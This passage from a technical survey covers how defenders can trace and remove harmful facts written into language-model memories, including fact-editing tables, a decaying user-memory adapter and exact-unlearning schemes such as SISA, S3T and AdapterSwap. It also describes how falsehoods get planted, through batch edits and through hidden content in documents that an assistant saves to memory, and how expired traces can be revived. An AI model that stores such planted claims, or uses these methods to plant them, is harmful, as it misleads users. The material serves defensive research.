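*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most thorough test of writing facts into such tables. Its base model was LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has 68.5 billion parameters, 31.4 billion of them in hashed tables for sequences of two to four tokens. The important difference from DeepSeek's Engram is that LongCat-Flash-Lite has no gate and averages the retrieved vectors with the token's own vector before the first layer.

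To change a fact, EngramEdit goes through three steps.

1. The model writes four rewordings of the statement, varying the words just before the subject.
2. With all weights frozen, the program searches for one vector δ that makes the model prefer the new answer in all five wordings when added to the memory's output at the subject's last token.
3. The program lists the sequences that each wording reads at that token and solves for one change per sequence, so that the changes add up to δ as nearly as possible. It penalizes large changes to short or common sequences, which unrelated text is more likely to read.

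Cai and colleagues store the result in a separate table instead of the hashed rows. The table holds one vector for each exact sequence, and they add that vector whenever the sequence appears. Two phrases that share a hashed row therefore don't share an edit, and the original tables stay intact. The separate table is already a partial write log, because it lists every edited phrase in plain text along with the total change.

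They tested the method on CounterFact, a benchmark of false statements, such as that the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux was English. Every edit in it is thus a small harmful write, and the scores measure how well an editor can plant a falsehood. Efficacy is the percentage of edited prompts on which the model finds the new answer more probable than the old one. Generalization is the same percentage on paraphrases that the editor never saw. Specificity is the percentage of questions about other subjects on which the model still prefers the original answer. After 2,000 edits, in batches of 100, the results were:

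| | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| Simple finetuning of the memory at the subject | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
| The same finetuning, with the four rewordings | 99.0 | 90.7 | 85.0 |
| EngramEdit without the rewordings | 99.5 | 75.0 | 85.6 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

All four versions almost always succeed on the prompt they were trained on. They differ in how well the new answer carries over to other wordings, mostly because of the rewordings rather than the more elaborate solver.

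The edits did little damage to unrelated knowledge. Of 17,534 questions about other subjects that the model answered correctly before the edits, it got 567 wrong afterwards. Of those 567 questions, 523 contained at least one edited sequence, usually from an edit to some other fact. A defender who looked up the sequences from one of these questions in the table of edits would nearly always have found a suspect edit.

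### Removal has to cover the rewordings

The model reads different rows for different wordings, even when they name the same subject. Take the false claim about the cat in *Rising Damp*, and assume for simplicity that each word is one token. When the model reaches the end of the title in "the cat in Rising Damp", it reads the rows for "Rising Damp", "in Rising Damp" and "cat in Rising Damp". If a sentence starts with the title, the model reads only the row for "Rising Damp" at that point. If a question refers to "the sitcom with the landlord Rigsby" instead, the model reads none of these rows.

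A defender who resets only the rows behind the reported question, or writes in the correct answer instead, may therefore leave the falsehood in place for other wordings. Simple finetuning at the subject reached 59.1% of paraphrases, so a correction made that way might leave about four in ten wordings with the false answer.

Removal works well when it covers all the wordings used in the write. For one fact at a time, Cai and colleagues switched off the changes to every sequence that the fact's five wordings read at the subject, an average of 4.7 of the 9,253 changes in the table. The model returned to the original answer on 5,228 of the 5,850 prompts where it had preferred the false one. The edits probably didn't cause most of the remaining cases, since the model had already preferred the false answer on about a tenth of the prompts before the edits. Switching off the same number of unrelated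 changes reversed none of the 5,850.

But the researchers knew the five wordings. Without a log, a defender would have to write many rewordings, compute the rows for each, and check them against the list of changed rows. Some rewordings would still match none of the changed rows. About 2% of the benchmark's paraphrases contained none of the sequences edited for their fact, and these accounted for half of the failures to generalize.

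The model's own reasoning can also supply the trigger. Li found that a stored fact rarely helped with questions that combined it with another fact, unless the question happened to end in the right words. With EngramEdit, the model answered 9.5% of two-fact questions correctly when asked for a direct answer and 36.9% when it first wrote out the steps, probably because those steps contained the edited phrases. The defender should therefore compute the rows for the user's question and everything the model wrote, including its reasoning.

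### Taking one edit out of a batch

Two facts in the same batch can require changes to the same sequence, and EngramEdit then chooses one compromise value for both. Let A be a matrix with a row for each wording and a column for each sequence, with a 1 where the wording reads the sequence and a 0 elsewhere. B holds the target δ for each wording, and L is a diagonal matrix of penalties. The changes U are

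U = (AᵀA + L)⁻¹AᵀB

This formula gives exactly how much of U came from each edit. If A_h and B_h are the rows that belong to the harmful edit h, that edit's share is (AᵀA + L)⁻¹A_hᵀB_h, and the shares of all the edits add up to U. A defender with a full log can compute the harmful share and subtract it.

But subtracting the harmful edit's share doesn't give the value the solver would have produced without that edit. For example, suppose two edits with one wording each share a single sequence, with a penalty of 1 and targets of 6 for the harmful edit and 3 for the good one. AᵀA is then 2, and the joint value is (6 + 3)/(2 + 1) = 3. The harmful share is 6/3 = 2, so subtracting it leaves 1. Solving again with only the good edit gives 3/(1 + 1) = 1.5.

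Subtraction removes the harmful target from B but leaves the harmful edit's wordings in AᵀA. It gives the value that the solver would have found if the harmful edit had stayed in the batch with a target of zero, and so it pulls the good edit towards zero as well. If U′ is the solution without the harmful edit, subtraction misses it by

(AᵀA + L)⁻¹A_hᵀA_h U′

which in the example is ⅓ × 1.5 = 0.5. The error is zero if the remaining edits change none of the sequences that the harmful edit's wordings read. Cai and colleagues prove that edits with no sequence in common can be solved separately with the same result, and in a run of 5,000 edits, 91% of the facts shared no edited sequence with any other fact. For those facts, deleting the vectors, subtracting the share and solving again all come to the same thing.

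Edits to overlapping facts were also the most likely to fail, making up 48 of the 49 that failed on their own prompts. Even a correct removal can disturb the remaining edits, so the defender should test the neighbouring facts afterwards. In the example, the joint value of 3 happened to match the good edit's target exactly, and solving again halves it.

Solving again within one batch takes a laptop well under a second, since a hundred edits involve only a few hundred sequences. The log can also be small. The five wordings determine A, and they share one δ of 3,072 numbers, which takes about 12 KB at four bytes per number. For 2,000 edits, the log needs about 25 MB, plus the text and the penalties.

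Later batches are harder to correct because EngramEdit computes each batch's targets on the model already edited by the earlier batches. If a later prompt contained a sequence that the harmful edit had changed, an exact replay would have to search for that prompt's δ again.

DeepSeek's own tables would add two further complications, hash collisions and the gate. A developer who wrote edits directly into the hashed rows would link unrelated phrases that share a row. Collisions would be rare at first, since 7,600 edited phrases of one length would produce only about two colliding pairs in a table of 16 million rows. The gate is the more serious problem, because it makes the memory's output a nonlinear function of the rows. Cai and colleagues describe how to adapt their method to a gate, either by gradient descent or with a linear approximation, but they tested only the model without one. An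 edit's share calculated from the linear approximation would be approximate, and the defender would have to solve the batch again and test the result.

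## A user-memory adapter with addressed columns

EngramEdit's table grows with every edit, so most edited facts have their own vectors. In a memory of fixed size, facts eventually have to share storage. *Some Memories Must Fade* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) describes a fixed-size memory built at Samsung Research America for an assistant that remembers facts about its user. The memory is a LoRA adapter of about 11 MB per user, attached to the small model Qwen3-1.7B, and its contents fade at controlled rates.

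### Two columns per fact

As in any LoRA adapter, the layer adds BA to a frozen weight matrix W. Here A has 32 rows, which never change, and B has 32 columns. If bᵢ is column i of B and aᵢ is row i of A, the layer computes

Wx + Σᵢ bᵢ(aᵢ·x)

A program called the router assigns each kind of fact, such as the user's job, to two of the 32 columns, the same two in every layer. There are 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 possible pairs, or addresses. Writing a fact trains only its two columns. When the user asks a question, the router picks the pair for that question and sets the other 30 columns to zero.

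For each incoming fact, a controller with 2 million parameters decides whether to write it, how deeply (from 20 to 150 gradient steps), and for how long. The last choice sets a decay constant τ of 25, 100, 400, 1,600 or 20,000 days for both columns. After Δt days, each column has shrunk:

bᵢ ← bᵢ · exp(−Δt/τᵢ)

A second adapter, frozen after its own training, reads the result. It learned to give the stored value when the trace in the columns is strong and to answer "Unknown" when the trace is weak or missing.

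Two of these choices help a defender. A never changes, so a logged change to B keeps its meaning, which isn't true of ordinary adapters. The model also reads only two columns per question, so a fact stored entirely in the other 30 can't have caused a bad answer.

### Recall and expiry in simulated histories

Real user histories rarely show when a fact stopped being true, so Vijayvargiya and Lokesh had Gemini 3.7 Flash generate 909 simulated histories, each covering 700 to 1,500 days. They replaced names with labels such as FRUIT_4 to keep the model from guessing answers from general knowledge. Some facts hold for years and others, such as today's lunch, for days. The correct answer is the fact's value while it is valid and "Unknown" after it expires.

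They tested the system on 15 histories that they had kept out of training, with 4,584 questions, and compared it with continual-learning methods on an ordinary adapter:

| | Recall while valid | Abstention after expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| EWC, which penalizes changes to important weights | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| PCGrad, which removes conflicts with recent gradients | 0.82 | 0.00 |
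| Column adapter, perfect router | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Column adapter, learned router | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The figures are averages over five classes of fact. The perfect router looks up each sentence template in a fixed table, which works only because the benchmark uses templates. The learned router compares meanings.

The zeros are expected, since the baselines have no way to make a fact expire. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) found a related weakness in adapters trained on one person's history. These adapters captured the user's style well but confidently made up facts they had not stored. Even the column adapter answered about two in five questions about expired facts when it should have abstained.

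A text store is much easier to audit, and its accuracy came fairly close to the adapter's. When Qwen3-1.7B managed the store itself, accuracy across the five classes was 0.50, against 0.56 for the adapter with the learned router and 0.60 with the perfect router. (One table in the paper gives 0.42 for the perfect router, which conflicts with the others.) The text store reached 0.64 when given the true lifespan of each fact.

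### What the controller already measures

The controller makes its choices using measurements that would also help an auditor. It uses the age of each column (the days since the last write). For the pair of columns at a fact's address, it also uses the norm (the overall size of their values) and the number of gradient steps taken there for this fact and for others.

The most useful measurement is a test the program runs before each write. It computes the probability of the incoming value twice, once with the two columns as they are and once with them empty. A large difference means the memory already holds the value. The test separated repeated facts from new ones with an AUC of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. A defender could run it on a reported falsehood to check whether the two columns hold it, without changing the memory.

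A column's norm adds less information, because a simple regression on the step counts and the time since the last write predicts it well (R² = 0.87 with the perfect router). But a norm far from the prediction might indicate that a write is missing from the records.

The paper describes no link from a column to the source text, no saved copy of the old values, and no list of individual writes. The step counts are running totals, so 120 steps on other facts could come from two writes of 60 steps or six of 20. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) describes a memory that does keep such a link, by recording which rows belong to each exchange with the user. A deletion request excludes those rows from later answers, but an attack could still detect that the memory had once held some of the deleted records.

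Weak writes add up, which makes the source link more important. With the perfect router, recall was 0.00 after one 20-step write, 0.29 after three, and 0.93 after five. Five documents could therefore together plant a falsehood that none could plant alone. Ding and colleagues describe a similar loss in text memories, where a summary of many sourced episodes no longer names any source.

Adding undo records would take a manageable amount of storage. Two columns are a sixteenth of the adapter, or about 0.7 MB. The average history contains 187 writes, so saving the old columns for each write would take roughly 130 MB per user.

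### Clearing one fact damages others

An address shares exactly one column with 60 others (2 × 30) and both columns with itself, so two facts stored at random addresses have a 61/496 chance, about 12%, of sharing at least one column. If the adapter holds 50 other facts, clearing a harmful fact's columns also clears at least one column from each of about six of them.

Those six would probably be unreadable afterwards. In tests with natural-language questions, recall was zero once both columns had shrunk to half their strength. This is only a rough guide, because losing one column entirely is a different kind of damage and Vijayvargiya and Lokesh did not test deletion.

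Restoring saved columns avoids the problem but, as with memory slots, only if no later write has changed them. The chance that ten later facts written to random addresses all miss both columns is (435/496)¹⁰, or about 27%. For twenty facts, it is 7%.

The learned router also complicates the search. For each address in use, it keeps a signature, which is a running average of the facts written there. If a new fact is similar enough to a signature, the router reuses that address; otherwise it allocates a new one. Each write gives the newest fact half the weight in the average, so after five more writes the first fact accounts for about 3%. The same question may therefore lead to different columns a few months later. To reconstruct which columns produced an old answer, the defender needs a copy of that day's signatures, whereas Engram's addresses can be recomputed at any time.

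A larger adapter reduces the overlap. With 64 columns, two random addresses share a column about 6% of the time. Accuracy also improved, from 0.65 to 0.70, when an oracle that knew each fact's true lifespan made the decisions. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh then gave long-lived facts 32 extra columns of their own, which raised recall of those facts from 0.33 to 0.70 with the trained controller and perfect router.

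Facts stored in fully separate units can be deleted with little effect on the others. *Engram Injection* (2026) stores facts this way, and removing the units for one set of facts cut recall of that set from 0.98 to 0.01 and left recall of the other facts at 0.97.

### Waiting for a harmful write to expire

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid invented facts about a user in outside material such as documents and web pages, and GPT-5.5 saved them to memory in up to 99.8% of cases. Timed decay would remove some of these facts even if no one noticed them.

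In the natural-language tests, a fact written with at least 60 steps had a recall of 0.88 to 0.96 at 90% strength, at most 0.19 at 70%, and zero at 50%. The decay formula turns these thresholds into waiting times:

| Decay constant τ (days) | Time until 70% strength | Time until 50% strength |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9 days | 17 days |
| 100 | 36 days | 69 days |
| 400 | 143 days | 277 days |
| 1,600 | 1.6 years | 3 years |
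| 20,000 | 20 years | 38 years |

A false claim about today's lunch would be gone in about two weeks, but a false claim that the user has no drug allergies looks like a permanent fact, so the controller would probably write it deeply and give it the longest lifetime. The controller's training rewards it for judging how long a fact will stay valid but doesn't teach it to judge whether the fact is true.

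Shared columns also make a fact's lifespan unreliable, because each write replaces the decay rates of the columns it touches. The claim about allergies might fade within weeks because a later write about lunch used one of its columns. Or a falsehood due to expire in days might get a 20,000-day decay constant from a later write about the user's profession. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh blame these replaced rates for much of the system's poor recall of long-lived facts. When they kept the slowest decay rate on each column instead, recall of those facts rose by about 13 points, but correct abstention on every other class fell below 0.05. Giving long-lived facts their own columns avoids this trade-off, but it protects harmful facts equally well.

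An expired column can also be recovered. Decay multiplies it by a known factor that never reaches zero, so anyone with the weights and the decay history could divide by that factor and restore the column, apart from rounding. Because weak traces add up, a shallow later write might also bring back an expired falsehood. The paper reports no relearning test to show how easily this could happen.

*Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (Ramesh, 2026) shows that a model can stop stating a record while still retaining traces of it. The tests used Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model that condenses a conversation into a running numerical state. Hiding a record from the model's attention layers stopped it from stating the record's code in all 40 test conversations. But an attacker who guessed the code and could see the model's probabilities still detected traces of it, with an AUC of 0.74.

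A defender who knows the correct value can overwrite the false one instead of waiting. When a fact had been written with 40 steps, a contradicting value written with 40 or more steps replaced it in the model's answers with probability 1.00 under both routers.

### Subtracting a fact from a sum

Some memories allow a much cleaner removal. Fountzoulas (2026), in *Kathleen Remembers*, added one to a tiny model that reads text byte by byte. The memory is a single vector m of 2,048 numbers:

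m = Σₜ βₜ (kₜ ⊛ vₜ)

Here vₜ is a fixed random vector for the byte at position t, and kₜ is a key computed from the seven bytes before it. Circular convolution, written ⊛, binds the two into one vector of the same length. The gate βₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how strong the write is. Applying the inverse operation with the same key returns a noisy copy of vₜ.

To remove a fact, Fountzoulas recomputed the bound vectors from the fact's text and subtracted them from m. With five facts in memory, recall of the deleted fact fell from 82.5% to 4.3% (chance is 3.8%). Recall of the other four rose slightly, to 84.1%, because the deleted fact no longer added noise. Subtracting each fact in turn also showed which one had produced a given byte of an answer. For correct bytes, this method identified the right source every time.

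The method works because each term depends only on nearby text, not on what m already holds, so distant writes would have been the same if one write had never happened. The gate depends on 16 bytes, so to match a memory to which the fact was never written, a defender would also have to recompute the few writes just after it. The method needs the fact's text and position, but no saved parameter values. The evidence comes from models with at most 3.4 million parameters, and the memory helped little in a model that worked with whole words.

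### Why trained columns resist subtraction

A gradient step depends on the values already in the columns. Once the model gives an answer confidently, the gradient for that answer shrinks, so a second write of the same fact moves the columns less than the first. Subtracting the first write leaves the second one too small.

Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, separated the part of training that can be subtracted from the part that can't. After t steps of gradient descent from weights w₀,

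wₜ ≈ w₀ − η Σᵢ gᵢ + Σᵢ f(i)

where gᵢ is the gradient for example i at the starting weights. The first sum doesn't depend on the order of the examples, so a defender can cancel one example by adding its ηgᵢ back. Each f(i) combines the curvature of the loss with all the earlier updates. Finding every term that involves one example can cost as much as the training itself. These terms would vanish if the loss were linear in the weights. In the column adapter, each layer's own output is linear in B, but the loss is not.

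Ramesh gives an exact condition for removing a record's influence from memories that update by Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁Aₜ + bₜ, where Aₜ transforms the old contents and bₜ is the new write. The defender saves the change that the record made, applies the later transformations to it, and subtracts the result. This gives the state without the record only if the record's effects on later updates cancel out. The saved change needs no adjustment if the memory is a plain sum, but if the memory decays column by column, the defender must shrink the change by all the decay since the write, which requires a history of each column's rates. The user-memory adapter would need that history too, and its later gradient steps would still carry the influence of the harmful write.

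Subtracting an outdated change can be worse than subtracting nothing. In Kimi Linear, after 4,096 further tokens, the typical record still changed the state by 4.5% of its size. Subtracting the properly adjusted change left a difference of 4.4%, while subtracting the original change left 27.5%. Replay from a checkpoint exactly matched the state without the record in all 80 conversations where Ramesh compared the complete state.

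*AI Engram* (2026) does subtract concepts from trained weights. It splits a finished weight matrix W into one part per concept:

Wᵢ = W Σᵢ (Σⱼ Σⱼ)†

Here Σᵢ is a covariance matrix computed for concept i, the sum in brackets runs over all the concepts, and † denotes a generalized inverse. The formula makes the parts additive, so any combination of them can be subtracted. But the formula doesn't use the order or size of the original training updates, so the result may not match a model that never learned the concept.

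Replay is probably the better choice for the user-memory adapter because the memory is so small. In a test on five users, processing a whole simulated history, including the questions, took an average of 702 seconds, so a defender could rebuild one user's memory without the harmful fact in about 12 minutes. The defender would need the source text and date of every write, and would have to choose between reusing the controller's recorded decisions and rerunning the controller, since the harmful fact may have influenced its later writes.

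## Adapters trained on separate slices of data

Replay can rebuild one user's 11 MB memory in 12 minutes, but retraining an adapter trained on a million documents takes far longer. A developer can reduce that work by splitting the data beforehand and training a separate module on each part. A harmful document can then affect only some of the modules, and the developer can identify them from the training records.

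### Exact deletion by bookkeeping

Suppose module i gets its parameters θᵢ from a training procedure 𝒜, which receives a dataset Dᵢ and the finished parameters of any earlier modules that it builds on:

θᵢ = 𝒜(Dᵢ, θ_earlier)

If a document is absent from Dᵢ and from the data behind every earlier module in the chain, deleting it changes none of the inputs to 𝒜, so it can't change θᵢ. The developer keeps every such module and deletes or retrains the others, which achieves exact unlearning. An auditor only has to check the records of what went into each module, and doesn't need a theory of what the weights store.

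Bourtoule and colleagues based their 2019 system, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), on this argument. The developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the model after each one. To delete data from slice 4, the developer retrains from the copy saved after slice 3.

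Methods that adjust a finished model to suppress a document's influence offer much weaker evidence. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) tested eleven such methods on TOFU. The four tests were whether the model forgot the requested data, whether it kept the rest, whether outsiders could detect the deletion, and whether the provider could demonstrate it. No method passed all four.

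Records have to cover every way a document can affect a module, including through how the developer divided the data. Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, point out that if a clustering algorithm forms the groups, removing one client's data may change the groups themselves, and the developer may have to retrain everything. Grouping by content is still attractive because a deletion may then affect fewer shards. In *IDSISA* (2026), a typical deletion request affected 8 or 9 of 10 shards when they were filled randomly, but only 4 or 5 when the researchers grouped examples by their influence on the model. IDSISA uses a cascading retraining procedure to keep the deletion exact.

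### S3T: one layer per slice

SISA saves a full copy of the model after every slice, which would take a lot of storage for a large language model. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) introduces S3T, which avoids this by freezing the pretrained weights and training LoRA layers one at a time on a growing set of slices. The developer first trains the LoRA matrices of the model's last layer on slice 1, with all the others switched off. The developer then freezes those matrices and trains those of the second-to-last layer on slices 1 and 2, and continues backwards through the model, training the i-th LoRA layer in this order on slices 1 to i.

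Suppose there are five slices and slice 3 contains a fraudulent web page. The first two LoRA layers finished training before slice 3 was used, but the third, fourth and fifth all trained on it. The developer can set those three layers to zero to recover exactly the model that existed after the second stage, without retraining. This requires storing only one model, instead of the series of copies that SISA keeps.

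The drawback is that the harmless slices 4 and 5 are lost too. S3T softens the loss by training several versions of the model in advance, each with the slices in a different order. With five slices, the developer can rotate the order so that each slice comes first once:

| Order of training | Slices still in use after a deletion from slice 3 |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2 |
| 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 1, 2 |
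| 4, 5, 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 1, 2 |
| 3, 4, 5, 1, 2 | none |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | 2 |

The developer switches to the third version, which keeps all four harmless slices. Whichever slice the first deletion removes, one of the five versions has that slice last. A single fixed order would keep two of the five slices on average. Later deletions do more damage. If the next one removes slice 1, the best remaining version keeps slices 4 and 5 but also loses slice 2.

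The rotations also delay the need to retrain from scratch. With five shards of four slices each, deletion requests hitting the 20 slices at random, and no retraining in the meantime, SISA has no usable model left once requests have hit the first slice of every shard. This takes 20 × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + ⅕) ≈ 46 requests on average. S3T with four rotations fails only after requests have hit all 20 slices, which takes about 72 on average. In an experiment with this layout, SISA ran out of working models after roughly 40 requests. Over 1,000 requests on an image dataset, S3T spent 2.8 times less time on deletions than SISA and 25 times less than full retraining. However, S3T requires more training at the start, because the developer has to train every rotation before release.

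Models trained layer by layer with S3T were about as accurate as models finetuned the ordinary way. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues taught Llama 2 models to follow instructions and tested them on eight benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 58.7 before this training, 61.1 after ordinary finetuning and 60.8 after S3T. The 13-billion-parameter model averaged 61.4, 63.4 and 63.5. These scores were measured before any deletion.

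The stack of layers could also help a defender who doesn't know which slice is harmful, although nobody appears to have tried this. The defender would switch on the LoRA layers one by one, in the order they were trained, and repeat the same question each time. If the bad answer first appears with the third layer, slice 3 is the most likely source. But the third layer also trained on slices 1 and 2 again, so the defender should check the result against a stack trained on the slices in a different order.

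### AdapterSwap: one adapter per data group

S3T's later layers depend on earlier slices. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) removes that dependence by training a separate LoRA adapter on each group of documents, always starting from the same frozen model. In the main experiment, the groups were 21 websites that together had about a million pages. When a query arrives, a small retrieval program converts it into a vector, compares it with clusters of vectors from each group, and attaches the best-matching adapter. The program can also skip adapters the user isn't permitted to use. To delete a page, the developer retrains one adapter without it, which takes up to 80 times less computation than finetuning on the whole collection.

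Fleshman and colleagues measured the effect by showing the model the first half of a document and calculating its perplexity on the second half (lower is better):

| Model | Adapter that trained on the document | Same adapter, retrained after the deletion | Best adapter from another website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 2.9 | 13.4 | 16.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 1.7 | 25.8 | 68.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.8 | 11.9 | 15.2 |
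| Mistral-7B | 1.4 | 15.4 | 28.2 |

Deletion clearly destroyed the memory of the document. But the retrained adapter still predicted deleted pages better than other adapters predicted pages from a website they had never seen, presumably because pages on the same site resemble each other. This is consistent with exact deletion, which removes a document's influence but not what the model can infer from the remaining documents. *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (2026) warns of the same problem with confidential information. A defender who deletes one false page should expect the model to repeat the claim if other pages on the site also make it.

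Each query uses a single adapter, so a log of the retriever's choices is enough to trace a bad answer to one group of documents. The retriever chose the adapter trained on the queried document 69% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attaching several adapters at once was more likely to include the right one but usually made the output much worse. With Gemma-7B, perplexity rose from 3.1 with one adapter to 588 with two.

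Deleted data can also remain in the retriever. Fleshman and colleagues fitted it on a sample of documents from each group, so a developer who deletes one of those documents must also refit the retriever, which takes little compute. *LoRA-Augmented Generation (LAG) for Knowledge-Intensive Language Tasks* (2025), a follow-up, instead selects adapters from a large library using only the adapters' own weights, so deleting an adapter also deletes all the information the selection program had about it. *PermDoRA* (2026) extends the use of separate adapters for access control by merging adapters for different subjects according to who may see what. To delete data there, a developer would have to rebuild every merged adapter that includes the affected one.

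*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) applies the same bookkeeping to much larger modules. Each data owner trains an expert, a full set of feed-forward networks, alongside a frozen public model. The finished system has eight experts and 37 billion parameters. Each expert has its own row in the router, the component that selects which experts process a token, so an owner can withdraw by removing the expert and its row. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but barely changed its other scores.

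A four-expert version of FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 on a set of benchmarks. A model trained jointly on all the data scored 51.5 with about twice the computation and 46.3 with the same amount. FlexOlmo's average was 46.7 without an optional step that weakens the guarantee. In that step, the developer tunes the whole router on public documents chosen because they resemble each owner's private data, so one owner's data can affect the other owners' rows.

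### MUNKEY: deleting a stored key

*Models Designed to Forget* (Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes MUNKEY, an image classifier in which each slice of data is a single training image. For each training image, MUNKEY stores a key, computed by a frozen encoder, and a token, a vector learned during training. To classify a new image, it finds the stored keys most similar to the new image's key, runs the network once with each of their tokens, and takes a weighted average of the predictions. Deleting a training image means deleting its key and token, which takes practically no time, whereas the competing methods took between 23 seconds and 32 minutes.

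After the researchers deleted 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, MUNKEY classified 92.6% of test images correctly. The same system retrained without the deleted images scored 92.4%. On images of skin disease, MUNKEY scored 81.1% and the retrained system scored 81.3%.

Laguna and colleagues still call the method approximate. The network that reads the tokens trained on every image, including those that users later delete, so the bookkeeping argument doesn't apply to it. During training, the system randomly hides either the image or the token, which encourages details of individual images to be stored in the memory instead of the network. When the researchers tested the network without the memory, an attack that tries to recognize training images did little better than chance. This is good evidence for image classifiers, but it doesn't guarantee that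 the network retains nothing from deleted images. Freezing a language model's dense weights before writing anything to memory would avoid the problem, because the frozen weights can't learn from the new data.

MUNKEY also needs only an image's identifier to delete the image, so the developer doesn't have to keep harmful or private material to be able to remove it.

### Versions and bisection

All these designs require the defender to know which data to delete. When a user reports a dangerous answer and nobody knows its source, saved versions of the adapter can narrow the search.

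The developer saves a dated copy after each update, along with a list of the new data and the identity of the base model. Recording the base model matters because an adapter's declared base can be wrong. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, randomly sampled 80 public adapters and found that only 7.5% matched their declared base model and made a non-trivial change to it. One adapter listed for Llama 3.1 had been trained on Llama 3. Including it in a merge lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by about 12 points.

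A defender can compare two versions of an adapter by subtracting their weight changes layer by layer. The comparison should use the product BA, since different pairs of A and B can have the same product. A sudden large difference may point to an unusual update, but a small update can also be harmful, so the defender has to test behaviour too.

Bisection, which programmers use to find the change that introduced a bug, reduces the number of those tests needed. Suppose a developer has updated an adapter daily for 1,000 days, the latest version gives the dangerous answer, and the original did not. The defender tests version 500. If it gives a safe answer, the defender next tests version 750, and otherwise version 250. Each test halves the range, so about 10 tests are enough (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97).

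Bisection assumes that the fault appears at one version and stays. Suppose it appears at version 200, disappears at 300 and returns at 700. Version 500 looks safe, so the defender searches the later half and arrives at 700. Bisection always finds a version where the answer changed from safe to dangerous, but here it misses the original cause, 500 versions earlier. The assumption is more plausible with isolated memory, because later learning rarely overwrites a harmful write.

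Faults that build up over several writes are harder to locate by bisection. In the user-memory adapter, a single weak write of a fact left no usable trace, but five weak writes made the fact readable. If the fact were false, bisection would identify only the write that made it readable, and the defender might delete that write and leave the rest. The defender should therefore measure the probability of the bad answer in each version tested, because a slow rise suggests that several writes contributed.

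Unreliable tests also mislead the search. If each test has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are right is only 60%. Running every test three times and taking the majority result raises that chance to 93%.

The versions must be stored as copies, because retraining may not reproduce them exactly. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that retraining one LoRA classifier in the same way changed its predicted label on 132 test examples. Storage is manageable for small adapters, since 1,000 versions of the 11 MB user memory would take 11 GB. *Macaron-V1* (2026) describes a much larger system with four LoRA adapters on a frozen base of 744 billion parameters. Each adapter has about 7.7 billion values, so at two bytes per value, 1,000 versions of one adapter would take about 15 TB. Storing 1,000 copies of the base would take about 1,500 TB.

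In *Macaron-V1*, a router sends each request to one of four adapters and the logs record which one answered, so the defender has to search only that adapter's history. But the developers warn that changes to the router, or to the surrounding software that gives the model its tools and instructions, can alter behaviour even if no adapter changes. A fair bisection therefore has to hold those parts fixed or treat each release of the whole system as a version.

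Finding the first bad version is only part of the repair. Its data list may contain thousands of documents, and reading what the adapter has learned is a separate problem. If each version continued training from the last, restoring the version before the fault also discards every later update. With AdapterSwap's separate groups, the developer would lose only the affected group's later updates.

### Finer slices and merged adapters

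Dividing the data more finely means each deletion destroys less good material, though Tavory, Gade and colleagues (2026) note in *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* that smaller shards leave each model with less data, and that every deletion request still takes one model out of use. Their alternative stores local corrections to a small frozen model as sums, from which the developer can subtract a deleted example's contribution exactly. It came within 2 percentage points of SISA's accuracy on 11 of 15 prediction tasks. But each deletion has a small chance of triggering a full rebuild, 0.5% in their tests.

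AdapterSwap's smaller groups usually gave better perplexity, but the experiment tested each adapter on completing documents it had trained on, and an adapter with fewer documents can memorize each one better. Finer slices would still reduce accuracy on questions that need facts from two groups, because combining adapters worked poorly. S3T also limits the number of slices, since each needs at least one layer. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so a single model can hold at most 32 slices.

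A developer who wants one model without a router may add all the adapters to the base weights. This ends the physical separation, because the merged matrix no longer shows which part came from which adapter. Kuo and colleagues show that it need not end exact deletion. If each adapter trained separately from the same base θ₀, the merged model is

θ = θ₀ + Σ τ_c

where τ_c is the change learned from data group c. Subtracting one τ_c gives the model that the other groups alone would have produced, apart from rounding. To save storage, Kuo and colleagues discard the individual changes and retrain the one they need when a deletion request arrives. They merged as many as 2,500 models in this way, and on one dataset with 500 groups, deletion took 250 times less computation than retraining on all the remaining data.

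The subtraction works only if the developer still has the data to be deleted and the retraining reproduces the original change exactly. The 132 changed labels show that ordinary LoRA training may not reproduce it exactly, although Abdullah X's fully controlled training runs did. The subtraction also fails for merging methods that let the adapters influence one another, such as TIES, which chooses the sign of each weight change by comparing all the adapters. Any module later trained on the merged model depends on every group in the merge.

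Simply adding adapters together also damages the model. Aharon and colleagues merged four public adapters that had passed their checks into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Accuracy fell 10.5 points on GSM8K, a mathematics test, and 18.3 points on HumanEval, a programming test. Adding the changes at half strength almost eliminated the mathematics loss but not the programming loss. Checking an adapter's base model and size can't detect harmful content, as the researchers acknowledge, so a backdoored adapter could pass.

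### Unidentified data and combined harm

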